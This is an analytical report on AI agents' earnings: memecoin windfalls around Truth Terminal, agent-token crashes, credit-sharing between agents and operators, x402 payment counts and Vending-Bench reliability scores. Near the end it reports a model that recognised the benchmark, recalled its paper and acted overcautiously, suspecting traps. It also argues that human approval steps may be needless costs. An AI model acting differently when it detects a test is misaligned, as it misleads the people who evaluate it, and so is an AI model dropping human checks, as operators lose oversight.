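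*FARTCOIN Price Plummets as Terminal of Truths Dumps $25 Million* (Amaral, 2025) values the deal at $25 million, but that figure may itself be a paper value rather than the price paid. Fartcoin fell by 13% in the day after the news, to around $1.45, which implies a price of about $1.67 before the fall. At that price, fifteen million tokens come to $25 million. A buyer who takes a large block and promises not to dump it would normally expect a discount on the market price.

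Even at half the market price, the sale would have raised more than $12 million. That is far more than the hundreds of dollars that agents have earned by selling things, and it is the strongest evidence for the windfall reading. Ayrey said that the bot's new foundation had enough capital to hire a team and give out grants, so the proceeds were probably not trivial.

The private deal avoided the collapse that the pool example predicts, but it still affected prices. CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% as Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN for Goatseus Maximus* reports that as Fartcoin fell, GOAT rose by 16% to about 32 cents because Ayrey had announced that part of the proceeds had gone into more GOAT. Money put into GOAT at that price would have lost about 96% by August 2026.

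It is uncertain how much the wallets still hold in late 2026, but the value of their GOAT tokens is easy to estimate. In January 2025 the bot had around 0.5% of the GOAT supply, and the plan was to keep it. If the bot still had those tokens in August 2026, they were worth about $69,000, not much more than Andreessen's original grant.

### Who was willing to pay

Andreessen's bitcoin is the clearest example of a person giving money to an AI. He asked for no share of anything in return, and $50,000 in bitcoin can be sold for very nearly that amount. Most of the other senders gave away tokens that had cost them little and hoped for publicity. The traders who bought GOAT and Fartcoin spent a lot of real money, but they paid it to other traders and expected to sell at a higher price. Ayrey told Agnew the result was "a lot of people making a lot of money" from the output of what was basically a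 baby.

Generosity towards an AI accounts for perhaps $50,000 of this money, with the millions coming from speculation on its fame. The windfall reading doesn't depend on the giver's motive, because an agent can sell a coin it received for advertising reasons as easily as one it received out of kindness, and the January sale suggests that the proceeds can reach eight figures. But the agent's income then depends on how many people want to gamble on it in a given month, and in GOAT's case most of them had left within a year.

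The episode also provides little evidence about whether people would lend to an AI or let one invest for them. Many of the senders only needed Truth Terminal to post, and none had to believe that it would use the tokens well.

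## Whether attention windfalls recur

After GOAT took off, people issued thousands of tokens for other AI projects, and early in 2026 a new set of agents set off a second craze. In both waves, most of the money went to projects that were not the first of their kind.

### The agent tokens of 2024 and 2025

Two projects made Truth Terminal easy to copy. The team behind ai16z, a venture fund run by its token holders and named as a play on Andreessen's firm a16z, published Eliza, a framework for building agents. Virtuals Protocol let users create an agent and sell a token tied to it. Its own token, VIRTUAL, peaked at a market value of $4.6 billion on January 1, 2025, according to BeInCrypto. The ai16z token, later renamed ElizaOS, fell from $2.26 to $1.10 in the week to January 13. The Block's *AI agent tokens reel from a steep market correction* (2025) puts its market value after the fall at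 $1.1 billion, which implies about $2.3 billion a week earlier.

Blockworks' *AI agent sector suffers 44% market cap wipeout* puts the whole sector's peak market value at about $20 billion on January 6, while The Block puts it at a little over $15 billion. These are paper values, and they belonged to token holders rather than to the agents. But they give a rough idea of how much speculators would stake on an AI persona other than Truth Terminal.

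The sector began to decline almost at once, losing 43.5% within about a week by Blockworks' count. BeInCrypto's *Crypto AI Agents Market Cap Falls 65% In One Month* puts its market value at $7 billion a month after the peak. Bitcoin held steady at around $95,000 in the week when ai16z halved, so the first drop was not just a general fall in crypto prices. Later losses had wider causes. McGrath (2025) reported in *Solana hits 5-month low as memecoin traders back off after $LIBRA scandal* that by late February the whole memecoin craze was cooling after a scandal over a coin called LIBRA.

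Most of these agents had little to offer once the excitement passed. Tiger Research's *AI Agent Market Map* describes them as chatbots for X or Telegram, built on models from OpenAI or Anthropic and barely different from memecoins in practice. A few did more, such as aixbt, which gave its token holders access to reports on crypto projects. But even the better projects depended on their token prices rising. When prices fell, they ran short of operating money, and most have suspended their services.

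In August 2026 the founder of ElizaOS declared its token dead, when its market value was about $2.1 million. By early September that had fallen to $1.3 million, according to CoinGecko's *Førende AI Agents-coins efter markedsværdi*, a list of agent tokens by market value. VIRTUAL had kept about a tenth of its peak value. The 659 tokens on the list were worth $3.12 billion in total, but the top five accounted for two thirds of that, and several of those five belong to networks that sell computing or data. The total therefore overstates how much value remained from the craze for AI personas.

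### The second wave in 2026

In January 2026, OpenClaw, a free program for running a personal AI assistant on one's own computer, became very popular with programmers. Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents were supposed to post, launched at the end of the month. Elon Musk called it the "very early stages of the singularity", and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was also impressed. By February 6, Karpathy had changed his mind and called it a "dumpster fire" (Fortune, 2026).

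A token named MOLT appeared alongside the site. It went from its lowest price on January 28 to its highest on January 30, according to CoinMarketCap's *Moltbook price*. YouScan, which sells social media monitoring, found that mentions of Moltbook peaked the next day, at 50,000. MOLT reached a market value of $93 million and then fell 75% within days, according to DL News' *What is Moltbook?* This wave took less than a week to build, while the first took three months from the launch of GOAT to the sector's peak.

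| Tokens | Peak market value | Later market value | Fall | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agent tokens | $15–20 billion, January 2025 | $3.1 billion, September 2026 | 79–84% | The Block, Blockworks, CoinGecko |
| VIRTUAL | $4.6 billion, January 2025 | $453 million, September 2026 | 90% | BeInCrypto, CoinGecko |
| ai16z, later ElizaOS | About $2.3 billion, January 2025 | $1.3 million, September 2026 | 99.9% | The Block, CoinGecko |
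| MOLT | $93 million, around the end of January 2026 | $209,000, November 2026 | 99.8% | DL News, CoinMarketCap |

MOLT may not have made any money for an agent, or even for Moltbook. DL News could not confirm any link between the token and the site's makers. Anyone can launch a coin named after a famous agent and keep the proceeds, so the agent may earn nothing from the attention it attracts.

The agent clawd.atg.eth, set up by the Ethereum developer Austin Griffith, is a better example of a repeat windfall. Sawinyh (2026) reports in *The AI Agent Economy Onchain* that somebody launched a token for it, CLAWD, and that the fees went straight to the agent's wallet. BingX's *What Is CLAWD Agentic Economy and How Does It Power Autonomous AI* puts the token's peak value at $34 million in late January, but the highest price on Coinbase's *About clawd.atg.eth* implies a peak of only about $11 million.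 By February 14 the token was worth $5 million.

Fees are easier to spend than gifted coins because the agent doesn't have to find a buyer for them, but they depend on people continuing to trade. Coinbase listed $92.6 million of trading in CLAWD over 30 days and $437,000 over the most recent 24 hours, about a seventh of the daily average. At an illustrative fee of 1% per trade, the agent would have earned about $926,000 in the month but $4,400 on the last day.

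By June 2026, all Moltbook and OpenClaw tokens together were worth $9.7 million, according to FX Empire's *Moltbook and Openclaw-Themed*. The second wave had better models and more famous admirers than the first, yet its best-known token peaked at 2% of VIRTUAL's highest value. More capable agents evidently don't automatically attract more speculative money. But we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference was due to fading novelty, because memecoin trading in general had cooled in the meantime.

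### How quickly attention fades

Researchers have measured the decay of novelty on several websites. Wu and Huberman (2007), in *Novelty and Collective Attention*, studied Digg, a site where users voted for news stories. They modelled the number of people who know a story after t minutes as

N(t) = (1 + r(t) × X(t)) × N(t − 1)

X(t) is a random number for how readily people pass the story on. The novelty factor r(t) starts at 1 and falls towards zero, so a story spreads quickly at first and then stalls, however many people know about it. Across 1,110 stories, novelty had a half-life of 69 minutes, and after three hours the factor was below 0.03. Some of this decay reflects the site's layout, since stories usually left the front page after an hour or two. Reddit posts last a little longer. *Measuring the impact of hits* (Medo and Rozanova, 2026) found that half of a post's comments arrive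 within five hours and 90% within about fourteen.

A persona can outlive any one of its posts, so these half-lives are too short to apply to an agent directly. The mechanism is more informative. Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, found that the average hashtag stayed in Twitter's top 50 for 17.5 hours in 2013 but only 11.9 hours in 2016. In their model, the growth rate of a topic is roughly

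imitation × (1 − saturation − competition)

Imitation is people joining in because others have. Saturation depends on how much the public has recently seen of the same topic, and competition depends on how much is happening elsewhere. The saturation term explains why a new AI persona with a coin isn't news once people have seen many others, even if its jokes are better than Truth Terminal's. Around the peak of the first wave, Haseeb Qureshi of the crypto investment firm Dragonfly predicted that the novelty of what The Block, paraphrasing him, called "chatbots with memecoins attached" would wear off.

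The public's memory also fades in this model, so an old topic can come back. That fits the second wave, which came after a year's gap, when Moltbook offered the new sight of a crowd of agents talking to each other.

Competition may matter less than the model implies. Medo and Rozanova tested whether a hit takes attention away from everything else, using comments on BBC Sport and Reddit and ticket sales at American cinemas. On Reddit, a hit multiplied total commenting by about 3.5. Other posts received fewer comments at the peak, but the effect didn't last. When a hit film came out, other films lost only about 5% of their ticket sales over five weeks. So a fascinating new agent may not need to take its audience from older ones, since people can spend more time online.

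Money is less flexible than time spent commenting, though. Somebody who has put $1,000 into one coin has to sell it, or find another $1,000, before buying the next. Blockworks describes how the favoured story in AI crypto moved in a single year from stand-ins for Nvidia and OpenAI to memecoins, then to agents, agent frameworks, investment funds and "swarms". Meanwhile it became trivial to add another token. Clawnch, a service through which agents launch coins on the Base blockchain, has indexed about 140,000 of them from its own launchpad and similar sources, according to Base. Spread evenly over that many tokens, the $9.7 million category would come to $69 each. (The two lists do not match exactly, so this is only an indication of scale.)

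An audience of AI agents would probably lose interest too. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) finds that on Moltbook, a post's chance of receiving new comments falls roughly in inverse proportion to its age, much as it does on human social media. Most posts fade quickly, but a few keep drawing comments for a long time.

### How many memecoins keep any value

An agent that receives free coins, as Truth Terminal did, also needs some of them to last. In the data behind *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (2026), only about 0.63% of coins launched on pump.fun even graduated to open trading. *The Memecoin Phenomenon* (2025) finds that fewer than 2% graduated on even the best day between October and December 2024, at the height of the first wave.

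The survival rate after that depends on how survival is defined. In *MemeChain* (2026), a dataset of about 31,800 memecoins on four blockchains, 47% showed no recent activity, ranging from 81% on BSC, a blockchain associated with the exchange Binance, to 9% on Solana. But recent activity doesn't mean a coin has kept its value. MOLT still trades every day, at 0.2% of its highest price.

Prices are a better test. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* reports price changes for 20,327 coins, of which 34% fell, 34% rose, and 32% stayed the same only because trading had stopped. The median gain among the coins that rose was 21%, and only 171 coins (0.8% of the total) gained more than 1,000%. These results probably make memecoins look better than they are, since coins without a usable price are missing. Even so, an agent that held a random selection would get nearly all its gains from a handful of coins, and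 would have to sell those before they fell.

### The TRUMP memecoin

Donald Trump launched a memecoin named after himself on January 17, 2025, three days before returning to the presidency. By July 2026 it had lost 97% of its value, and nearly a million wallets had losses totaling $3.8 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Coin Has Lost 97% of Its Value* (2026). Everson (2026), in *‘Thin Air,’ Real Money*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, puts the losses at $3.2 billion and describes them as a transfer of wealth to a small group of early buyers. Trump's financial disclosure shows at least $1.4 billion in 2025 from all his crypto ventures, including the memecoin. Everson found no sign that Trump had put in any of his own money.

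Attention windfalls and the collapses that follow them are not specific to AI. The TRUMP coin lost about the same share of its value as the agents' coins did, but more money came in before it fell, which is some evidence for the windfall reading. Truth Terminal's tens of millions on paper were far below the most that attention can bring in.

But Trump was already one of the most famous people in the world. He also had political power, and Everson argues that some of the money in his crypto ventures came from foreign governments and people seeking pardons. An agent can't grant pardons, and it would first have to become famous some other way.

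The TRUMP coin may also have drawn speculators away from AI tokens, but it cannot have started their decline, because the agent sector had lost more than 40% of its value before the coin existed.

### Manufacturing attention

Truth Terminal took off only after Andreessen noticed it. A more persuasive agent might not need such luck. It could study what spreads, write for particular audiences and change its material before people tired of it. In the model of Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, saturation applies to a topic rather than to whoever posts about it, so an agent that kept finding new topics could partly escape the decline in attention. Some human entertainers do this for decades. A few memecoins have also stayed in the news, including Dogecoin, whose longevity Fortune (2024) attributes to Musk's support.

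An agent could also run thousands of personas at once and wait for one to succeed. If 0.63% of coins graduate, a thousand launches should produce about six graduates. But everybody else can do the same, and the rate will fall if launches multiply faster than buyers.

Music gives the best measure of what happens when AI content becomes abundant. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, from October 2026, the streaming service Deezer reported receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks made up more than half of all uploads on peak days but only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent. If 85% still were, real listening to AI tracks would account for between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams.

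This is limited evidence, because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and new uploads of any kind compete with decades of existing music. A good AI musician might do far better on equal terms. But better songs would not change Deezer's policy, and any platform that controls recommendations can limit an agent's reach in the same way.

Faking an audience is easier than winning one. A security firm quoted by DL News said a single bot created more than 500,000 fraudulent accounts on Moltbook. Fake followers can make a persona look popular, which might tempt real traders to buy its coin. But they bring in no money themselves, and any platform or trader that discovers them has a reason to stop trusting the persona.

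Building a lasting audience is the most promising of these ideas, but there is little evidence of it so far. In September 2026, long after most of its rivals had shut down, aixbt's token was still worth $22 million, with $13.5 million of trading in a day, possibly because aixbt gave its followers information they could use. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found something loosely similar. Attention to Wikipedia articles and scientific papers had not sped up the way attention to hashtags had. But an agent that people follow because it is useful is close to having customers, and its income would then depend less on novelty than on whether its followers will pay.

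### How far better models would help

A better model could raise the chance that any one persona finds an audience, and could probably hold that audience for longer. It would not bring back the novelty of the first AI millionaire or give speculators more money to spend, and other agents would soon have it too. Most likely, windfalls will recur at irregular intervals, when agents do something people have not seen before, and their size will depend at least as much on crypto market sentiment as on the model.

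For an operator, relying on attention windfalls is closer to holding a lottery ticket than to owning a business that can reinvest its earnings. The evidence that windfalls recur would be stronger if a single agent attracted a paying audience several times, doing something different each time, after people had stopped caring that it was an AI.

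## How much of the money the agent itself earned

An agent usually earns money jointly with a human operator, who has opened the accounts, paid for the model and often publicized the project. The total doesn't show how much each contributed. This makes it hard to extrapolate from one agent's earnings to those of many copies, since the operator can't be copied along with the agent.

### What goes into an agent's income

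Most of what people contribute to an agent's earnings falls into eight categories: the idea, the seed money, the accounts and identity, the audience, the filtering of outputs, physical work, decisions, and legal cover. Filtering means choosing which of the model's outputs others see. Physical work includes carrying boxes and clicking through web pages that block software. Legal cover is a person or company that can sign contracts and be held responsible.

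For each input, we can ask who supplied it and how much less money would have come in without it. That loss often has little to do with how much effort the input took. Ticking a box to prove that one is human takes a few seconds, but an agent that can't get past the box may have no shop. We can also ask what a replacement would cost. An agent with a little money could pay a stranger to tick the box, but a famous supporter is hard to hire.

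### Ayrey's part in Truth Terminal

Agnew calls Ayrey the "human operator" of Truth Terminal, and Ayrey contributed to almost every input on the list. In *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (BBC, October 2025), Walker describes how the bot posts. A program named World Interface lets it open applications, browse the web and read its feed on X. The bot writes possible replies but can't post any of them without Ayrey. If it seems about to post something truly harmful, such as a call to riot, he prompts it for more options.

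A person choosing among candidate replies can make a hit much more likely. Suppose one candidate in twenty is funny enough to spread. A bot that posts one at random has a hit 5% of the time, while a person who reads ten will find at least one hit about 40% of the time. Ayrey says he tries to pick the reply that best represents the AI's intent, which would make the gain smaller. Outsiders can't measure the gain without seeing the candidates he rejected.

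Ayrey told Walker that he asked the bot several times whether it endorsed or condemned GOAT, and that he approved the post because the bot endorsed the coin "in all of the branches". If so, it made no difference which of the outputs he chose, since any of them would have had the same effect. But the coin would not have had the bot's endorsement without his approval.

Other people supplied much of the rest. A stranger made the coin, Andreessen brought the audience, and a committee later arranged the sale of the Fartcoin. Ayrey also praised GOAT online himself. The model mainly contributed the jokes, the persona and an obsession that somebody could turn into a coin. Even these came partly from a human, since Ayrey had goaded the chatbots whose conversations produced the mock religion. He gives the model more credit, arguing that his training only brought out what was already in Llama.

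But Ayrey would probably not have made millions by posting the same jokes under his own name. The money depended about equally on him and the bot, so it is hard to say whose it was.

### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, uses such what-ifs to divide the money. Each party's share is the average amount it adds, taken over every order in which the parties could have joined.

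Suppose an agent alone would make $0, its operator alone would make $10, and both together make $100. If the agent joins first, it adds nothing, and the operator then adds $100. If the operator joins first, the operator adds $10 and the agent adds $90. The agent's average is $45 and the operator's is $55. For two parties, the general formula is

agent's credit = ½ × (agent alone) + ½ × (both together − operator alone)

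Shapley values always add up to the actual total. Crediting each party with the income that would be lost without it may seem simpler, but the agent would then get credit for $90 and the operator for $100, a total of $190 out of an income of $100.

These splits are only as accurate as the estimates of what each party would have earned without the other, though, and nobody has run Truth Terminal without Ayrey. They also ignore effort. When neither party can earn anything alone, each gets half, so a person who only gives permission can receive as much credit as the agent that did all the work.

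A model's share of the credit also depends on its competitors. Suppose a second, equally good model becomes available, and the operator makes $100 with either model or with both. Averaged over the six possible orders, each model now gets $15 and the operator gets $70. The first model works as well as before, but its share falls because it is now easier to replace.

### Why the agent's solo income matters more

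The agent can get the same credit in two projects with very different prospects. In the example above, the agent earns nothing alone and gets credit for $45. If another project also brings in $100, but the agent alone would make $40 and the operator alone $50, the agent's credit is again $45.

A thousand copies of the first project's agent, with no people added, would earn nothing. The same number of copies of the second project's agent would earn up to $40,000 if there were enough customers. The windfall reading's argument from copying works only if agents are like the second one.

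A better model can also raise the joint income without changing what the agent earns alone. If the first project's income grew from $100 to $1,000, the agent's credit would rise to $495, nearly half of the total, but a thousand unsupervised copies of the agent would still earn nothing.

Many real agents fall in between, because they need a person only now and then. If each one takes ten hours of somebody's week, the number of willing people soon limits how many can run. If each takes ten minutes, one person with a 40-hour week could look after 240 of them. To extrapolate, we would want to know how much an agent earns unaided, how much human time it needs when it can't work alone, and how both figures change from one model to the next.

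### HustleGPT

The earliest well-known case dates from March 15, 2023, the day after GPT-4 came out. Jackson Greathouse Fall, a designer, told the model that it was "HustleGPT", that it had $100, and that its only goal was to turn this into as much money as possible without breaking the law. He also told it, "I will do everything you say" (Fortune, 2023).

GPT-4 proposed Green Gadget Guru, a website about eco-friendly products that would earn commissions on purchases made through its links. According to the banking company Mercury, GPT-4 also told Fall how to design the site and wrote a prompt for an image generator to make the logo. Windows Central's *ChatGPT tried to run a business... it failed* lists the first day's spending as $8.16 for the domain name, $28 for hosting and $40 for advertisements on Facebook and Instagram.

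GPT-4 had no browser or bank card, so by the usual definition it was not an agent. Fall did the buying and building for it, and it would have earned nothing on its own.

Fall also supplied the audience. Know Your Meme records 20 million views and 95,200 likes for his first post about the experiment, and Mercury reports that he went from 3,000 followers to more than 100,000 in ten days. The project then attracted up to $7,700 in donations and investment, or 77 times the original budget, but the business failed. The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT* compares the experiment to the fall of Icarus and describes a backlash after the viral success.

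Most of the $7,700 came from people who were drawn to the story of an AI with $100, and hardly any of it can have come from the website's commissions. Fall might have raised very little without GPT-4 to attract attention. In that case, the model's Shapley value would be up to about $3,850, even though it could not have bought a domain name on its own.

### The agent that bought its own computer

By 2026, agents could do much more of the work themselves. That February, an operator who posts on X as itsMeBennyB gave an agent named Earendel $50 and challenged it to earn $750 for a Mac mini. *I gave my AI agent $50*, the operator's own account, reports that Earendel reached the goal in seven days.

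Earendel started with a free set of prompts for AI models. It wrote the prompts, designed the PDF and the cover, set up a website and posted its origin story on X. On the first day, it got 43 downloads and $3.55. On the third day, it released a larger set of 102 prompts and let buyers pay any amount from $12 up. After five days, revenue had only just passed $25. Then several large payments over two days brought the total to $880.30.

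Those payments don't look much like ordinary sales. The 26 paying customers paid an average of about $34 each, and the five largest purchases the operator lists, from $50 to $185, totaled $519.50. Buyers have little reason to pay $185 for a set of prompts when the same file costs $12. The operator thinks buyers "were voting for the experiment", which would make much of the $880 a windfall from attention too.

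The operator had set up the software, dealt with CAPTCHAs (tests meant to keep programs out), uploaded files to sites that blocked the agent, approved its posts on X, and said yes or no to its ideas. He also posted about the project on Reddit, where one post drew more than 200,000 views. Downloads rose from 43 to 156 that day.

That post may not account for the whole result. The Reddit traffic had faded by the third and fourth days, but the large payments arrived on the sixth and seventh, and the operator doesn't explain what brought those buyers. Some may have come from X, where Earendel's telling of its own story got 13 times as many impressions as its posts about statistics. The operator doesn't subtract the cost of model usage, so the profit after compute costs is unknown.

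| Input | HustleGPT, 2023 | Truth Terminal, 2024 | Earendel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Fall's experiment, GPT-4's business | Ayrey's bot, a stranger's coin | Operator's challenge, agent's products |
| Seed money | Fall | Ayrey, then Andreessen | Operator |
| Accounts and identity | Fall | Ayrey | Operator |
| Audience | Fall | The bot, with help from Andreessen | Operator and agent |
| Filtering of outputs | Fall promised none | Ayrey | Operator |
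| Physical work | Fall | Ayrey and his team | Operator, where sites blocked the agent |
| Decisions | GPT-4 | Shared | Agent, subject to a yes or no |
| Legal cover | Fall | Ayrey, later a foundation | Operator |

The biggest change between 2023 and 2026 is that the agent did more of the work itself. Fall had to carry out GPT-4's instructions one by one, whereas Earendel built nearly everything it sold. People still provided the money, identity and legal cover in all three cases.

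What agents earn with little help has not risen in the same way. MMM-Bench comes closest to measuring this, although Andon Labs supplied the money and set the rules. Average sales were about $55 per business, and every business lost money. In three years, models have gone from being unable to trade at all to trading at a loss. That is some progress, and the step to profit could be small, but there is not yet a profit to extrapolate from.

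### What the x402 totals measure

Some observers consider the total volume of machine payments, which seems enormous, rather than individual agents. Most figures concern x402, a payment protocol that Coinbase introduced in May 2025. A program requests something from a server, such as data, and the server replies with the code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. The program repeats its request with a signed authorisation to pay. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the signature, records the payment on a blockchain and covers the network fee.

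*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, found about $52.7 million across 198.9 million such payments, or roughly 26 cents each. *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports a much lower count from Chainalysis, another analytics firm, as of the end of September 2026.

The gap of 60 million exists mainly because Chainalysis counted only payments on Base, while TRM also included the Solana and Polygon blockchains. Ling and colleagues counted 49.5 million payments on Solana by late June, which would account for about four fifths of the gap. Their totals for Base and Solana add up to 186 million payments worth $53.2 million, close to TRM's figures.

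Some differences in method remain. Ling and colleagues had counted 136.7 million payments on Base by June 23, and at the average pace of the preceding months the total would have reached about 151 million by the end of September. Chainalysis probably applied a somewhat stricter rule about which payments to count.

| Count | What it covers | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM, in Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
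| Chainalysis, in Ishtiaque | Base, to September 2026 | 138.5 million | Not reported |
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Solana, same period | 49.5 million | $9.0 million |

Other definitions give very different totals. Visa and the data company Artemis counted $15.0 million up to April 2026, after removing the test payments and wash payments (transfers that only inflate the total) that they could identify. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) matched payments on Base to the published addresses of 21 facilitators and found 11.64 million payments worth $639,049. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counted every payment with the same kind of signature on five blockchains, but 88% of that money went through a single contract for moving dollars between blockchains, which has nothing to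 do with agents.

Payment counts are easy to inflate because the facilitator pays the network fee, and services have a reason to inflate them because public rankings favor those with many transactions. Ling and colleagues found that three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times in two weeks in November 2025, which was a fifth of all the payments on Base in their study. Another operator, lnpay, generated 31.6 million payments by circulating money among its own wallets, at a net cost of $6,917.

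Not all of the remaining payments come from AI either, since an ordinary script can make the same payments as an agent. Hodge first removed payments from a wallet to itself, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million. He then applied two tests for agents. Under the loose test, he counted any payer whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size. The strict test also required activity over several months and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller.

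Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining money, or about $154,000 to $1.9 million, passed the tests. Hodge acknowledges that the tests may miss agents that repeatedly buy the same thing from one seller. He estimates the recent volume from agents at only $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

And this is money that agents spent. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a developer fills an agent's wallet and the agent pays for data or computing as it works. In the Chainalysis data, about 90% of qualifying active wallets received another deposit within 30 days. This suggests that people find the agents useful enough to keep paying for them, but not that the agents support themselves.

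What sellers receive is closer to a measure of earnings, although many sellers are presumably companies rather than agents. Bitquery found that the median seller on Base received $2.50 in August 2026, and that fewer than 6% of July's sellers received anything in August. Of the 95 sellers that had at least 1,000 payments in July, nearly 97% were still trading in August. A small group may therefore have found regular customers, unless some of them were paying themselves.

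### Exaggerated autonomy and unnecessary caution

Operators have a financial incentive to make their agents sound independent. Ayrey told Walker that Andreessen checked privately whether Truth Terminal was autonomous and sent the $50,000 once he was satisfied. At the time, the bot could not post without Ayrey's approval. Fabian Stelzer, who founded a platform for building agents, compares the interest in the bot to "an audience wanting to suspend their disbelief".

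Exaggeration can be unintentional. Earendel's operator lists "distribution" among the things the agent handled by itself, but he lists posting to Reddit and other communities among his own tasks. He is open about both, but someone who read only the headline would think an AI had earned a computer unaided.

However, an agent may not have needed every human step. Ayrey says letting Truth Terminal post freely would be easy but "irresponsible". CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* describes a similar check in wallets, where an agent can propose a payment but often has to wait for a person to approve it. Such steps may have more to do with how far people trust agents than with what agents can do.

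These approval steps could disappear quickly because they cost money. If the person approving payments earns $20 an hour and spends ten seconds on each one, every approval costs about 5.6 cents, which is more than five times the value of a one-cent payment. An operator can switch the step off at any time. The amount agents earn on their own could then rise without any improvement in the models, and the history of human approvals would have made the agents look more dependent than they were.

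It is hard to tell a needless precaution from a useful one. If a person reviews 1,000 posts and rejects ten, the review added almost nothing if those ten were merely dull, but it may have saved most of the income if one of them would have got the account banned. An operator could find out by running two copies of an agent with small budgets, one with approvals and one without, for long enough that a rare disaster could occur.

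## Staying reliable over a long run

An agent can run well for a week and still make a ruinous mistake every few months. This hardly matters in a short experiment. But an agent whose capital grows 10% a month would need ten years to turn $10,000 into $1 billion, and it would have to stay in business the whole time.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose one serious mistake, such as sending all the money to a fraudster, ends the business for good. If an agent gets through each day without such a mistake with probability p, and the days are independent, then over n days

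chance of survival = pⁿ

An agent that is 99% reliable each day has a 2.6% chance of lasting a year without failing. At 99.9%, the chance is 69%. Over ten years, 99.9% daily reliability gives a 2.6% chance, and a 69% chance requires 99.99%.

The effect on income is smaller, because an agent earns something before it fails. If it clears $10 a day until then, it can expect to make about $965 in its first year at 99% daily reliability and about $3,060 at 99.9%, compared with $3,650 for an agent that never fails. A fairly high risk of ruin is therefore tolerable for a small business but not for a plan that depends on years of compounding.

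Most real mistakes are not fatal, though. An agent that orders too much chocolate can sell it at a discount, and the shop in *Project Vend* stayed open after Claude had sold metal cubes at a loss. A better estimate of the daily risk is therefore

chance of ruin = chance of a serious error × share of such errors not repaired in time

An agent that makes a serious error one day in twenty but repairs 98% of these errors has a 0.1% daily risk of an unrepaired error. It is as likely to last the year as an agent that makes a serious error one day in a thousand and never repairs any. An operator can also make errors easier to survive, for example by limiting how much the agent can spend in a day.

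The days are not independent either. If half of all agents have a 2% daily risk of ruin and the other half have none, the average agent is 99% reliable on the first day. About half of the agents will still be running after a year, far more than the 2.6% expected if every agent had a 1% daily risk. Extrapolating from an average error rate can therefore understate long-run survival.

### A simulated year of selling snacks

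Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which replaced a simpler version from earlier in 2025, is the best-known test of whether agents can keep a business going. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It pays $2 a day for the machine, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten consecutive days.

The agent searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, and moves deliveries from a storage room to the machine. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or don't deliver what they promised. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, normally averaged over five runs.

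A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. If one message in a thousand contained a fatal error, at least 95% of runs would fail before the end of the year. The better models finish with a substantial profit, so their fatal errors must be much rarer.

Memory is a large part of the difficulty. An agent produces 60 to 100 million tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) in a run, but according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, it can access only about 69,000 at a time, and the software automatically removes older ones. At the end of the year, it can access roughly a thousandth of what it has written and has to rely on notes and reminders for the rest.

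The same page lists a score of $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025. The September 2026 scores below come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which used six runs per model. The November scores come from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a short report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

| Model | Date | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
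| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | $5,478 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $14,428 |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $9,235 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | $16,484 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $9,628 |

The top score tripled in a year. A run costs little compared with these balances, at $810 for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol, which reached 93% of Astra's score.

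But newer models don't always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 made about $1,900 less than its predecessor, Opus 5. Fable 5.2, which is newer still, came only twelfth. It recognised the test and remembered details from the benchmark's paper, such as each product having a fixed sensitivity to price. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap. It placed small orders, so it missed wholesale prices and paid about 40% more for the same goods. It also had trouble remembering things, and Andon Labs thinks its caution explains only part of the low score.

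The score measures more than reliability. Andon Labs finds that the best models use their tools as steadily at the end of the year as at the start, and that they also buy at good prices. A model that haggles better will score higher even if it makes just as many mistakes.

### Two routes to $63,000

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the simulated year, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The best model so far has made about a quarter of that. Forecasts of when models will make the full amount depend mostly on which curve is used to extrapolate.

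Andon Labs fits a straight line through the record scores, which rises by $822 a month. Starting from GPT-6 Astra's score,

($63,000 − $15,515) / $822 ≈ 58 months

This would put agents at $63,000 in the middle of 2031.

An exponential curve assumes a constant percentage increase instead. From Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-6 Astra, the top score rose by a factor of 2.83 in ten months, or about 11% a month. At that rate,

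ln(63,000 / 15,515) / ln(1.11) ≈ 13 to 14 months

Now the date is late 2027, more than three and a half years earlier.

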